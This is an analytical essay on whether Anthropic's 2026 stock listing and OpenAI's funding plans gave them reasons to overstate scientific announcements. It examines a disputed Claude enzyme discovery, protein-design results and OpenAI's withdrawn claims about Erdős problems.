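# Do stock market listings distort how AI companies publish scientific results?

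## The argument and the listings behind it

Companies that build artificial intelligence increasingly publish scientific results, including proofs, enzymes, candidate drugs and systems that diagnose disease. In 2026 two of the largest, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), took legal steps towards selling shares to the public. Critics argue that selling shares corrupts the science because it gives a company a reason to announce discoveries early, overstate them, and withhold what outsiders would need to check them. This is plausible, but scientists exaggerated their results long before any of them held stock options, so exaggeration alone doesn't show that a share sale caused it.

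### How a company lists its shares

An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. In the United States, the company must register the sale on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which the company must give investors before they buy. The company may begin with a confidential filing, a draft that only the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can read. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted such a draft and that this gave it the option of going public after the SEC finished its review. It had not set a price or the number of shares.

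The public prospectus comes next. The company must publish the S-1 and all its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, the series of presentations in which managers pitch the shares to investors, as the software vendor AllMind explains in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that existing shareholders were selling alongside the company, and that the company would receive nothing from their part of the sale. It also states that the SEC, which reviews a company's disclosures but does not repeat its experiments, had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

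Anthropic privately showed its third-quarter figures to a group of investors on 14 October, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic Could IPO Any Time Now* (Yildirim, 2026). The general public did not get the prospectus until twelve days later. The law also limits what a company may say in public throughout an offering, a restriction known as the quiet period.

The company and its underwriters, the banks that manage the sale, then set a price. They usually publish a range, collect orders from investors and fix the final price the evening before trading starts. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November proposed 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). On 18 November, strong demand led the company to settle on $83. The sale raised more than $81.3 billion, the most that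 any IPO has raised at the outset, and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That value is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that do not exist yet but that staff and others have a right to receive.

Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, as planned. The first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the $83 offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. By the close the price had slipped to just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. By the next evening, a Friday, it was $88.30, about a fifth below the first trade but still slightly above the offer price.

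Most insiders could not sell their shares at the time because of the lock-up, an agreement that bars them from selling for a set period after an IPO. The standard term is 180 days in *Shares eligible for future sale*, the law firm Cooley's sample wording for a prospectus. Anthropic chose a staged release instead. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. They can sell further blocks from dates listed in the company's prospectus.

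OpenAI is further from listing. It filed confidentially on 8 June, a week after Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing, telling Fortune that, with everything happening in AI safety, this was "an ill-advised moment to go public" (quoted by Yildirim). *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported that by mid-November the company was aiming for 2027 and closing a private funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. So in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic went through a listing while its closest competitor stayed private, an unplanned contrast that is useful for studying the effects of a listing.

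### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the critics' case looks like this:

1. Investors value these companies mainly for scientific and technical progress that they expect in the future.
2. Announcements of results change those expectations.
3. Verification, meaning a check by people or tools independent of the announcer, can take longer than the period in which present owners sell.
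4. The staff who write the papers own shares.
5. When a company has to correct a result, part of the loss falls on people who bought after the announcement.

If all five are true, present owners can profit from a claim that later fails. They are not equally well supported.

It is hard to dispute that investors were paying for Anthropic's future. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so its $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times annualized sales. It is less clear how much of the future investors expected was scientific, but Anthropic did promote its science to them. The company wrote in its S-1 that it had "started to directly make biological discoveries with Claude", a passage quoted in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026). Its example was a molecular machine that might be useful for gene editing, apparently the enzyme find that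 a Copenhagen scientist had already disputed in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In a roadshow video, chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI would eliminate cancer and Alzheimer's disease within a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*. The day after the debut, CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* presented curing disease as the company's plan for sustaining growth.

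The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the same prospectus differently, concluding in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the core of the business plan is AI that speeds up the making of better AI. Investors reacted most visibly to sales. After revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters but grew by only 45% in the third, some investors considered cutting their valuation by about half a trillion dollars, as Yildirim relays from Reuters. The discovery of an enzyme is unlikely to change anyone's valuation by that much. So the premise is strong if it concerns technical progress in general, but much weaker if it concerns discoveries in biology or mathematics. The critics' best reply is that even an investor who cares nothing for enzymes may take such a discovery as evidence of how capable the models are.

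The least documented step is whether announcements change expectations. Anthropic's shares had no exchange price before 19 November, but there were substitutes. Mowshowitz used prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, to estimate that the third-quarter figures had reduced the company's value by about 4%. Traders also used perpetual futures, contracts that track a share's price without ownership of the share, and on the morning of the debut these implied a gain of 25%. Someone could compare such prices with the dates of scientific announcements, but the stock fell by about 9% between its first and second closing prices, and an effect of 0.1% would be undetectable among movements of that size.

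How long it takes to check a result depends almost entirely on the field. A program such as Lean can confirm a machine-checked proof, one written so that software can test each step, in hours or less. Repeating a laboratory experiment takes months, and a clinical trial takes years. Anthropic took 171 days to get from its confidential filing to its first day of trading. Specialists therefore had ample time to find any error in a mathematical claim made in June before anyone sold a share on the exchange, but they may not have had time to check a claim about what an enzyme does in living cells. If the critics are right, distortion should be worst in fields where checking is slow.

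Up to 315 million shares held by staff, former staff, consultants and directors other than the founders could trade on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At that day's closing price, they were worth about $30 billion. This total covers thousands of people and does not show what any particular paper's authors hold or whether they sold. Anthropic has considered making its rank-and-file employees sell only through preset trading plans, according to a report by The Information relayed in AskFuzz's *Anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post IPO* (2026). Such a plan fixes sales in advance, so that an employee cannot sell on news that outsiders lack. It would not stop a company from timing its news to suit sale dates that it already knows.

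The later buyers are easier to identify. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for private (retail) investors. Most of them have to rely on the announcement because they can't hire a biochemist to read a paper on enzymes, as a pension fund can.

### Four forms of distortion

Distortion is a departure from how the same company would have published the same result without the financial incentive. It takes four forms, here with invented examples:

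- *Early announcement*: publicising a result before anyone has verified it. A company issues a press release about a new antibiotic while its laboratory is still repeating the first test.
- *Overstated claim*: describing a result as newer, larger or more autonomous than the evidence supports. A company credits its model with finding a compound "on its own" when chemists had picked it from a list of four hundred suggestions.
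- *Selective publication*: publishing favourable results and holding back unfavourable ones. A company tries its model on twenty diseases and writes up the two where it worked.
- *Withheld detail*: announcing a result without the data, methods or model access that others need to check it. A company reports that its system out-diagnosed doctors but releases neither the cases nor the system.

Distortion is hard to prove because the definition relies on a comparison with something nobody can observe. A careless paper is not distorted if the same researchers would have been just as careless at a university. The four forms also differ in how easily an outsider can spot them. Withheld detail is obvious on the day of the announcement. Early announcement leaves a record of dates, so it is the easiest to study. Showing that a company overstated a model's autonomy requires knowing what the people involved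 did. Selective publication is the hardest to spot, since the eighteen failures in the example leave no public trace.

### When an early announcement pays

A small calculation shows when haste is in the owners' interest. Suppose that a company has a promising result and can either announce it now or wait until others have verified it. Let *g* be the gain to present owners from announcing now instead of later. Let *p* be the chance that the company will have to correct the claim, and *l* the loss in the company's value if it does. Finally, let *s* be the fraction of this loss that falls on the present owners, with the rest falling on people who have bought from them or from the company in the meantime. The expected loss to present owners is then *s* × *p* × *l*, and announcing early pays when

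*g* > *s* × *p* × *l*.

A company worth $1 trillion can illustrate the argument, using invented numbers chosen to be small. Announcing early brings a gain (*g*) of 0.1%, or $1 billion. There is a 30% chance (*p*) of a correction, which would cause a loss (*l*) of 0.5%, or $5 billion. The expected loss is 0.3 × $5 billion = $1.5 billion, or 0.15% of the company. If the present owners bear all of it (*s* = 1), it exceeds their $1 billion gain, so they do better to wait. If new buyers own half the company by the time the correction comes (*s* = 0.5), the present owners' expected loss is only $750 million, so they do better to announce early. Announcing early benefits them when *s* is below *g* / (*p* × *l*), which is two thirds here.

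A lock-up affects *s* by ensuring that the present owners still hold most of the company when the correction arrives. Without one, every insider could in principle sell on the first day, and the present owners' part of a later loss could fall close to zero. The table below shows Anthropic's schedule. MarketWatch took the share numbers from the prospectus, along with the total of about 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the offering. The last two columns are calculated from these figures by division, on the extreme assumption that every insider sells every share as soon as the rules allow.

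| Date | Shares newly free to trade (millions) | Part of the company in new hands, at most | Lowest possible *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026, the offering | 1,127 | 8.4% | 0.92 |
| 19 November 2026, first-day staff sales | 315 | 10.8% | 0.89 |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 | 13.0% | 0.87 |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 | 15.3% | 0.85 |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 | 17.9% | 0.82 |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 | 20.6% | 0.79 |
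| After the results for 2026 | 1,700 | 33.2% | 0.67 |

On the invented values of *g*, *p* and *l*, an unverified announcement would not have made money for Anthropic's owners as a group at any point in 2026. They would break even only after the annual results, and only if everyone sold all their shares. The percentages are rough, because some of the shares that become free to sell will be new ones not included in the total of 13.4 billion. Still, the result tends to count against the critics' argument, because a listing that transfers a twelfth of a company to new owners leaves the old owners with most of the loss from a failed claim.

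The argument can still be defended. The people who decide on an announcement are not the owners as a body, and an executive or researcher who plans to sell at the first opportunity has a lower personal *s* than a founder who plans to hold for decades. The calculation also treats *g* as fixed, but it varies a great deal over time and is largest just before pricing, when a higher share price brings the company more money for the same number of shares. However, an owner who cannot sell does not profit from a temporary rise in the price, so a lock-up lowers that owner's *g* as well as raising *s*. The formula omits the change in *g* and so understates the effect of a lock-up.

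The inequality also implies that an IPO can change the decision only when *g* lies between *s* × *p* × *l* and *p* × *l*. In that range, announcing early is a bad bet for owners who have to keep their shares but a good one for owners who can sell them. Outside it, something else explains the haste. For example, if the chance of a correction is 10% instead of 30%, the expected loss is 0.05% of the company, less than the gain of 0.1%. Announcing early then pays even when the owners bear the whole loss, so a company that never meant to sell shares would do the same.

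### Rival explanations

At least four other factors could explain hasty or inflated publication near a listing, and every case has to be tested against them.

One possible explanation is the race for priority. Scientists give credit to whoever publishes first, so a team that suspects a competitor is close will hurry whether or not its employer has shares to sell. If priority is the motive, the timing should depend on the competitor's progress rather than the financial calendar. The team should also publish the full proof or data, because a claim without them earns little credit. Withheld detail is therefore evidence against this explanation, but it is not by itself evidence that the IPO is responsible, since companies also withhold methods to protect trade secrets.

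Private fundraising is harder to separate from a listing because it creates the same incentive. The company is still selling shares, but to fewer people. Anthropic closed a $65 billion round, at a reported valuation of $965 billion, roughly a week before its confidential filing, according to The Next Web. Both explanations therefore predict the same behaviour for anything it announced in May or June. OpenAI is a better test case because Altman postponed its listing in September. If its announcements stayed just as early and bold afterwards, the listing was probably not what drove them. This comparison is also imperfect, since OpenAI was raising private money again by November. According to Dina, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that round was unplanned and began when investors called after a mistaken news report. If so, OpenAI cannot have timed earlier announcements to fit the round,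 though they may well have helped it raise the money.

Another possible motive is marketing to customers. Anthropic sells a product called Claude Science, and a discovery made with Claude advertises it. Announcements made for this purpose should cluster around product launches, name the product, and be aimed at laboratories and drug companies. They should also continue at the same rate after the shares start trading and the lock-up expires. An effect of the IPO should instead fade as the selling dates pass, or at least shift towards the next dates that matter.

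The last candidate is the ordinary academic habit of overstatement, for which a study of university press releases provides a comparison. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 releases on health-related research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the peer-reviewed papers behind them and the news stories that followed. In 40% of the releases, the advice to readers was more direct than in the paper. In 33%, the causal claim was stronger than in the paper, for example because the release presented a correlation as a cause. Of the releases on animal or cell research, 36% exaggerated how far the results applied to humans. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

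None of these universities was about to list on an exchange. A company that overstates a third of its results is therefore doing about what universities do, and only a clearly higher rate, on the same scoring method and in a comparable field, could be evidence that the IPO had an effect. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more news coverage than others. If the same is true of companies, the gain *g* from overstating a claim may be smaller than press officers suppose. The baseline covers only medicine and health in one country, well before the present AI companies existed. It can be used to assess overstated claims but not early announcement, because every release in the sample accompanied a peer-reviewed paper.

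Evidence for the IPO explanation would have to be something that the rival explanations do not predict. Lock-up dates are promising, because 5 January 2027 has no significance for a competing laboratory or a drug company buying software. If announcements clustered just before such dates and corrections just after them, the pattern would be difficult to explain in any other way. But there are only a handful of dates, and two or three well-timed papers could be chance. The quiet period also complicates the test, because a cautious legal department may hold announcements back in the weeks when the incentive to make them is strongest, so a lull before a listing does not show that the incentive was absent.

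Comparing one company with itself over time avoids some of these problems. If a research group used to wait for outside replication before publicising a result, stopped waiting in the months before a listing, and resumed afterwards, academic habit and marketing don't explain the change very well, because both were present throughout. Competition from a close rival working on the same problem still might. Internal records would be better evidence than any of these patterns. An email in which managers weigh a publication date against the date the shares are priced would come close to settling the question for that company, but outsiders seldom see such emails unless a lawsuit or a regulator forces their release.

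## Anthropic's biology announcements in 2026

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. The company had filed a confidential draft of its prospectus sixteen weeks earlier, and the prospectus would not become public for another month. Biologists objected to the announcement within days. The case is a nearly ideal test of the critics' argument because the share sale was near and experiments in the field take months.

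### What the agents found

Some bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, carry the gene for a reverse transcriptase. This enzyme copies RNA into DNA, the reverse of what cells normally do, and laboratories have used such enzymes for decades. Anthropic reported on the DNA surrounding one such gene in "jumbo" phages, which have unusually large genomes. The gene sits beside a partner gene of unknown function and an array of DNA units, each about 200 letters long, in which a short sequence repeats at even intervals. In the company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the combination array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

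Evenly spaced repeats interest biologists because of CRISPR, an immune system in bacteria. A bacterium with CRISPR stores snippets of viral DNA between repeats and copies them into short RNAs. These guide a protein to any matching DNA, which the protein cuts. Researchers turned this into a gene-editing tool by supplying their own guides. RNA might also guide another enzyme that has its own array, in which case people might be able to program that enzyme too. However, ART has none of the *cas* genes that sit near a CRISPR array and encode its proteins, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*.

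The search began with a single written brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins). Copies of the model Claude Mythos 5, working as agents with their own tasks and tools, did the rest. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. According to Constantin, in 21.5 hours the agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

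ART came from a detour in which one agent, while going through the raw DNA next to an odd enzyme, noticed a repeating pattern. According to Constantin, the agent described the pattern as visible "by eye". Before reporting it, the agent counted the repeating units, compared them with known systems and looked for earlier papers. A conventional search program would probably have missed the pattern, because it sorts sequences by features its designers chose beforehand. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model would notice something it hadn't been told to look for, and in this case it did.

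Human scientists then confirmed in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection. A virus is unlikely to make that much of something useless, so the array probably has a function. But the team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. The comparison to CRISPR therefore rested on the arrangement of the parts and the presence of the RNAs, and nobody had observed the system doing anything to DNA.

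### The blog post and the technical report

Anthropic published two accounts of its enzyme research on the same day, a technical report for specialists and a blog post for general readers, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), an article on a small news site, set many of their passages side by side. The table compares the two documents. The tokens in its last row are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

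| Point | Blog post | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Credit in the title | "Claude discovers" | "Autonomous AI agents discover" |
| The search | Scientists gave "only high-level direction" | Agents worked "without human intervention" |
| Analysis after the search | Scientists' part was "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work" | "The authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code" |
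| Novelty | Earlier studies had identified the enzyme; Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the repeats and the partner gene | "A novel family" of enzymes from jumbo phages |
| Function | Unknown, with work "ongoing" | Unknown; the authors "have not shown that the RT is active" |
| Likeness to CRISPR | Shares its features with a handful of systems, "all of which are programmable" | The array suggests a system directed by "a repertoire of distinct RNAs" |
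| Size of the search | About 950 agents, 210 million tokens, 21 hours | 949 sessions, 215.6 million tokens, 21.5 hours |

The third row contains the only real contradiction. If the authors directed the analysis that followed the search, then they did more than write a prompt and do some laboratory work. That analysis presumably turned one agent's note about odd repeats into the description of a family of enzymes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful than his company's post. He wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Bot Mutiny.

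On other points, the post makes no stronger claims than the report. Both titles credit the AI, and the post claims less novelty because it acknowledges that others had already identified the enzyme. The figures in "950 agents" and "949 sessions" differ only by rounding, although "agents" sounds more like a workforce than "sessions" does.

The sentence about programmable systems is harder to judge. Anthropic wrote that ART has features found together in only a few other systems, all of which people can program. This may be accurate, but it leads the reader to expect that ART will be programmable too. The technical report's caveat that the enzyme may not even be active would have corrected that impression, but a lay reader is unlikely to have opened the report.

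One claim that is stronger in the publicity than in the paper is not unusual compared with what Sumner and colleagues found in university press releases. They did not score claims about how much of the work a machine had done, which hardly came up in 2011, so there is no baseline for the kind of overstatement that matters most here.

### Who noticed the repeats first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Mestre first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not yet published. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, told the newspaper, "Many of us know about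 these systems."

Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work" on ART. That is a good answer about scientific credit, which by convention goes to whoever publishes first. But it doesn't support the claim in the company's blog post that Claude appeared to be the first to *notice* the repeats. If Mestre is right about his own team, Claude was at best the first to publish them. The post hedged with "appears", but Anthropic could have avoided the problem by claiming only that it had found no earlier description.

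Anthropic could probably have learned of the problem, too. If many specialists knew these systems, a few weeks of comment on a draft might well have drawn a response from one of them. The company did show the draft to at least one outsider, the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute. Amodei also acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system "in some ways similar", according to Bot Mutiny, which cites TechCrunch.

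Mestre's objection also helps Anthropic in one respect. A rival group had seen the same repeats a year earlier, which independently confirms that they exist, and anyone with the phage's sequence can check them in an afternoon. The dispute is over who saw them first, how much help the model had, and how important the observation is.

A more serious suspicion was that Claude's information about the repeats came from Mestre. His team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished findings in the process. He told The New York Times he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre is giving up Claude anyway, according to the press digest *Media Monitor* (2026).

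Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as his own but did not allege deliberate copying, Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence against a leak. They write that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats while reading the DNA itself, and they traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Claude therefore didn't need to remember the pattern from someone's manuscript, though a half-remembered hint could still have influenced which stretch of DNA an agent read. Anthropic also controls all the evidence, including the training records. With the complete transcripts and the original brief, outside researchers could judge both the possibility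 of a leak and the extent of human guidance far better than they could from any company statement.

### What counts as an AI discovery

Lucas Harrington, a biologist, argued that even if Claude did see the repeats first and without help, this would not amount to much. In a widely shared post, he wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The chair and chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The announcement Harrington was criticizing had repeatedly invoked CRISPR, and the history of CRISPR supports his argument. Researchers first described the CRISPR repeats in 1987, and twenty years passed before anyone showed that they belong to an immune system.

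Zhang was more favorable in a comment that Anthropic included in its post. He called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and wrote that it "merits further investigation", which is close to what Harrington thought. Zhang's comment does not endorse the claim that Claude worked autonomously. Anthropic also chose to print the comment, so it cannot replace peer review, which the report had not been through.

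In *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (MIT Technology Review, 2026), James O'Donnell argued that AI companies now present their systems as discoverers rather than as instruments for scientists, such as microscopes. That fits poorly with how new knowledge usually comes about, through collaboration and a growing stock of tools. Narrowing 200,000 candidates to a handful is legitimate scientific work, and it is notable that a general-purpose chatbot can do it. But if the test is whether Claude *itself* made a discovery, the only possible verdicts are "breakthrough or bust", in the words of *Media Monitor*'s summary. Harrington proposed that companies set the bar high now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI does find a fundamentally new mechanism.

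The headline credited Claude with all four parts of a discovery: choosing where to look, noticing an anomaly, establishing that it is more than a quirk of the sequence, and explaining what it is for. Anthropic's scientists chose to look at reverse transcriptases, a promising place to start because in bacteria these often come with partner proteins and RNAs. Claude noticed the anomaly. People then established in the laboratory that it was more than a quirk of the sequence, with Claude running the code. Nobody had explained what it was for. As a headline, "Claude noticed an unusual pattern that may be worth studying" would have been accurate and still impressive.

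Journalists mostly repeated the headline claim. The summary of Bassi (2026), *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, in Smithsonian magazine, called the work a major advancement because the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own, but said the system's usefulness was unclear. Manney (2026) was titled *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed*, the claim that Mestre disputed a few days later. Once the dispute was public, some coverage overstated the criticism. The Turkish title of Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) refers to an alleged "stolen scientific discovery", a more serious accusation than Mestre had made.

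The enzyme announcement is the clearest example of overstatement, one of the four forms of distortion, because of its claims about autonomy and about being first to notice. It was also partly premature. The repeats and the RNAs were solid findings when Anthropic published them, but nobody had verified what would make them important, and the company said so in both documents.

Selective publication is possible, though nothing proves it. The agents filed 19 reports, and the headline came from one of them. Readers could judge how good the agents are at this work from the record of all 19, since a search that produces one interesting lead and 18 mistakes is much less useful than one that produces 19 leads.

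As for withheld detail, Anthropic published a technical report, and anyone can examine the repeats. But in August the company wrote that it was blocking life science tasks in its most capable model, because the same abilities might help someone make a biological weapon. An outside biologist therefore probably could not run the same model on the same database to see whether it would find ART again. The safety reason is respectable, and it applies to a private company as much as to one about to list, but the block leaves Anthropic as the only judge of how autonomous its agents were.

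The questions about the enzyme remained unanswered for the rest of the listing process. When Anthropic edited the post's page on 28 October, two days after publishing its prospectus, the summary still described an enzyme system "whose function is still unknown".

### Faster drug design, claimed in June and tested in August

Before the enzyme announcement, Anthropic had claimed in June, when it introduced Claude Mythos 5, that some steps of drug design ran about ten times faster with the model. That figure means little unless one knows which steps were timed, and against whom. Two months later, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reported a proper experiment on one of those steps.

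Claude's task was to design minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a target in this way. Claude received a long prompt, internet access, a set of papers and specialised design programs already used in the field. It then worked for 24 or 48 hours without scientific guidance. It submitted 30 designs for each target, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested whether they bound.

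Two older models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, produced 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets. When the models tackled all the targets in one session, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs and 22.6% of Opus 4.8's worked. Mythos Preview's success rate was 35.1% when it could take one target at a time. Anthropic put the usual rate at 10% to 15%, calculated from a public collection of designs.

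Part of that advantage may come from the choice of targets, since most were standard benchmarks that other groups had already studied at length. Anthropic guarded against copying by requiring original designs and including two targets from recent competitions. In a direct comparison on a protein called RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound to the protein, compared with 3.7% of the designs that people had entered in a competition.

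The company also reported its failures. None of its 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a smooth and flexible bacterial protein, bound well enough to count. On TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, the weaker model succeeded and the stronger one failed, and Anthropic wrote that it did not know why. In a footnote, the company disclosed that it had left out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped together and the measurements were inconclusive. Anthropic also released its prompts, its computer models of the proteins and the experimental data, so sceptics can order and retest any of the designs.

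These results don't show that drug design became ten times faster. The study measured how often designs worked, and nobody timed a human specialist on the same targets. By the post's rough figures, the computational part takes an expert with modern software days and often weeks, while Claude needed one day per target. That is a tenfold difference if the expert needs ten days. But each of Claude's one-day sessions could use up to 2,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, which is about a hundred chips running around the clock. An expert with a hundred chips would presumably be faster too. The August results also came from models other than Mythos 5, so they could not have confirmed a claim about Mythos 5.

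Even if design really became ten times as fast, the whole job would speed up by much less. If, for example, design takes ten days and laboratory tests take another four weeks, cutting design to one day shortens the total from 38 days to 29, which is 1.3 times as fast. Clinical trials would add more time. Anthropic acknowledged in August that a good binder is only the first step towards a drug, and that minibinders are not a standard type of medicine.

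The second experiment in the same post shows how much such a ratio depends on the comparison, and to its credit, Anthropic published all the figures. Claude Opus 5 took 23 minutes to process a chemical sample's raw measurements from a nuclear magnetic resonance machine, which chemists use to confirm a molecule's structure. Anthropic said this analysis and a purity test, which Claude ran in parallel, usually take half an hour to an hour in total. Claude was about 250 times faster than the contract laboratory if the comparison is with the four days its finished report took to arrive. But the laboratory's own records showed about two minutes of hands-on work per spectrum, which would make Claude more than ten times slower.

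The June claim is a case of withheld detail, because readers could not tell what the tenfold figure compared. It was probably also an early announcement. Anthropic described the August data as the first laboratory results from these experiments, so it had none to support the claim in June. The August study shows hardly any distortion, except that the summary gives the score as 14 out of 15 and the discarded target is mentioned only in the notes.

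### Commercial plans and the link to the IPO

Anthropic sells biologists Claude Science, a program that combines databases and analysis tools, and its early users include the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to the trade publication R&D World. At the launch, Anthropic also announced its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases, which ordinary drug companies tend to leave alone. It presented the programme partly as a way to gain credibility with the companies it wants as customers. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, one of the two executives who made the announcement, is also an author of the enzyme report, so he had a part in both the science and the sales effort.

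Marketing explains the August study well, since Claude designed the proteins inside Claude Science and Anthropic used the post to invite chemists to try Claude Science on their own data. It is a weaker explanation for the enzyme announcement, because the agents ran on a model that most biologists could not use for such work. But Anthropic wrote in August that an access programme for scientists was among its highest priorities, so it may have been advertising something it hoped to sell later.

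The timing also has an innocent explanation. On 18 September TechCrunch revealed that Anthropic was running a biology laboratory, which the company confirmed without giving details. Five days later it announced the laboratory's first result. The work must have been well advanced by then, because writing a technical report and getting comments from an outside expert takes more than five days, but the leak may have determined the announcement date. The financial calendar did not require such haste either. Anthropic could have spent a month collecting comments from specialists and still published on 23 October, three days before the prospectus came out, although that would have been too late for the private meeting with investors on 14 October.

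Comparing August with September also counts against the IPO as the main cause. Anthropic was already moving toward a listing in both months, yet in August it employed outside laboratories, described its failures and released its data. If the prospect of selling shares were enough to corrupt a publication, the August study should have suffered too. A critic could answer that the incentive grows as the pricing date approaches, and that a new enzyme makes a better story than a table of hit rates. Two announcements are too few to show which explanation is right. On 20 October, six days before the prospectus, Anthropic published a third, about proteins that Claude had designed against scorpion venom. It may have been part of a pre-listing campaign or simply the next result in a busy research programme.

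The best evidence of a connection is in the prospectus. In it, Anthropic told investors that AI might "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine" and perhaps cure cancer, as CBS News quotes it. Its example of a biological discovery was apparently ART. Mestre's objection had been public for a month by then. So the company used the disputed result to help sell shares, whatever its reasons for announcing it in September.

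But Anthropic wrote in the blog post that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, while in the prospectus it wrote that the company makes discoveries *with* Claude, which is how O'Donnell thought AI companies should talk. Anthropic was more careful about autonomy with investors, who can sue over a misleading prospectus, than with readers of its blog. The prospectus also suggested a possible use in gene editing, a less careful claim than Amodei's in September, when he wrote that the "biotechnological utility (if any)" of ART was not yet clear. No known email, draft or testimony ties the date or wording of the September announcement to the share sale.

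## OpenAI's mathematical announcements in 2025 and 2026

Mathematical claims are much quicker to check than Anthropic's claim about its enzyme. OpenAI made a series of them between October 2025 and November 2026, and checking became far faster over that time. At first a mathematician had to object on social media, but by the end OpenAI was publishing machine-checked proofs with its announcements. If companies distort results because checking is slow, the later announcements should be less distorted than the earlier ones.

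### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,103 of the many problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with references to published solutions. In October 2025 another mathematician, Mark Sellke, posted that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had dealt with ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made "significant partial progress" on eleven more, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then told a wider audience, "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that it had made progress on 11 others and that all of them had "been open for decades".

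Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that listing a problem as open on his site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", as Slashdot quotes him. GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom had missed. Weil deleted his post, as did Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher. Bubeck said that people had misunderstood him, but the AI critic Gary Marcus did not believe this explanation. Demis Hassabis, who runs the competing laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

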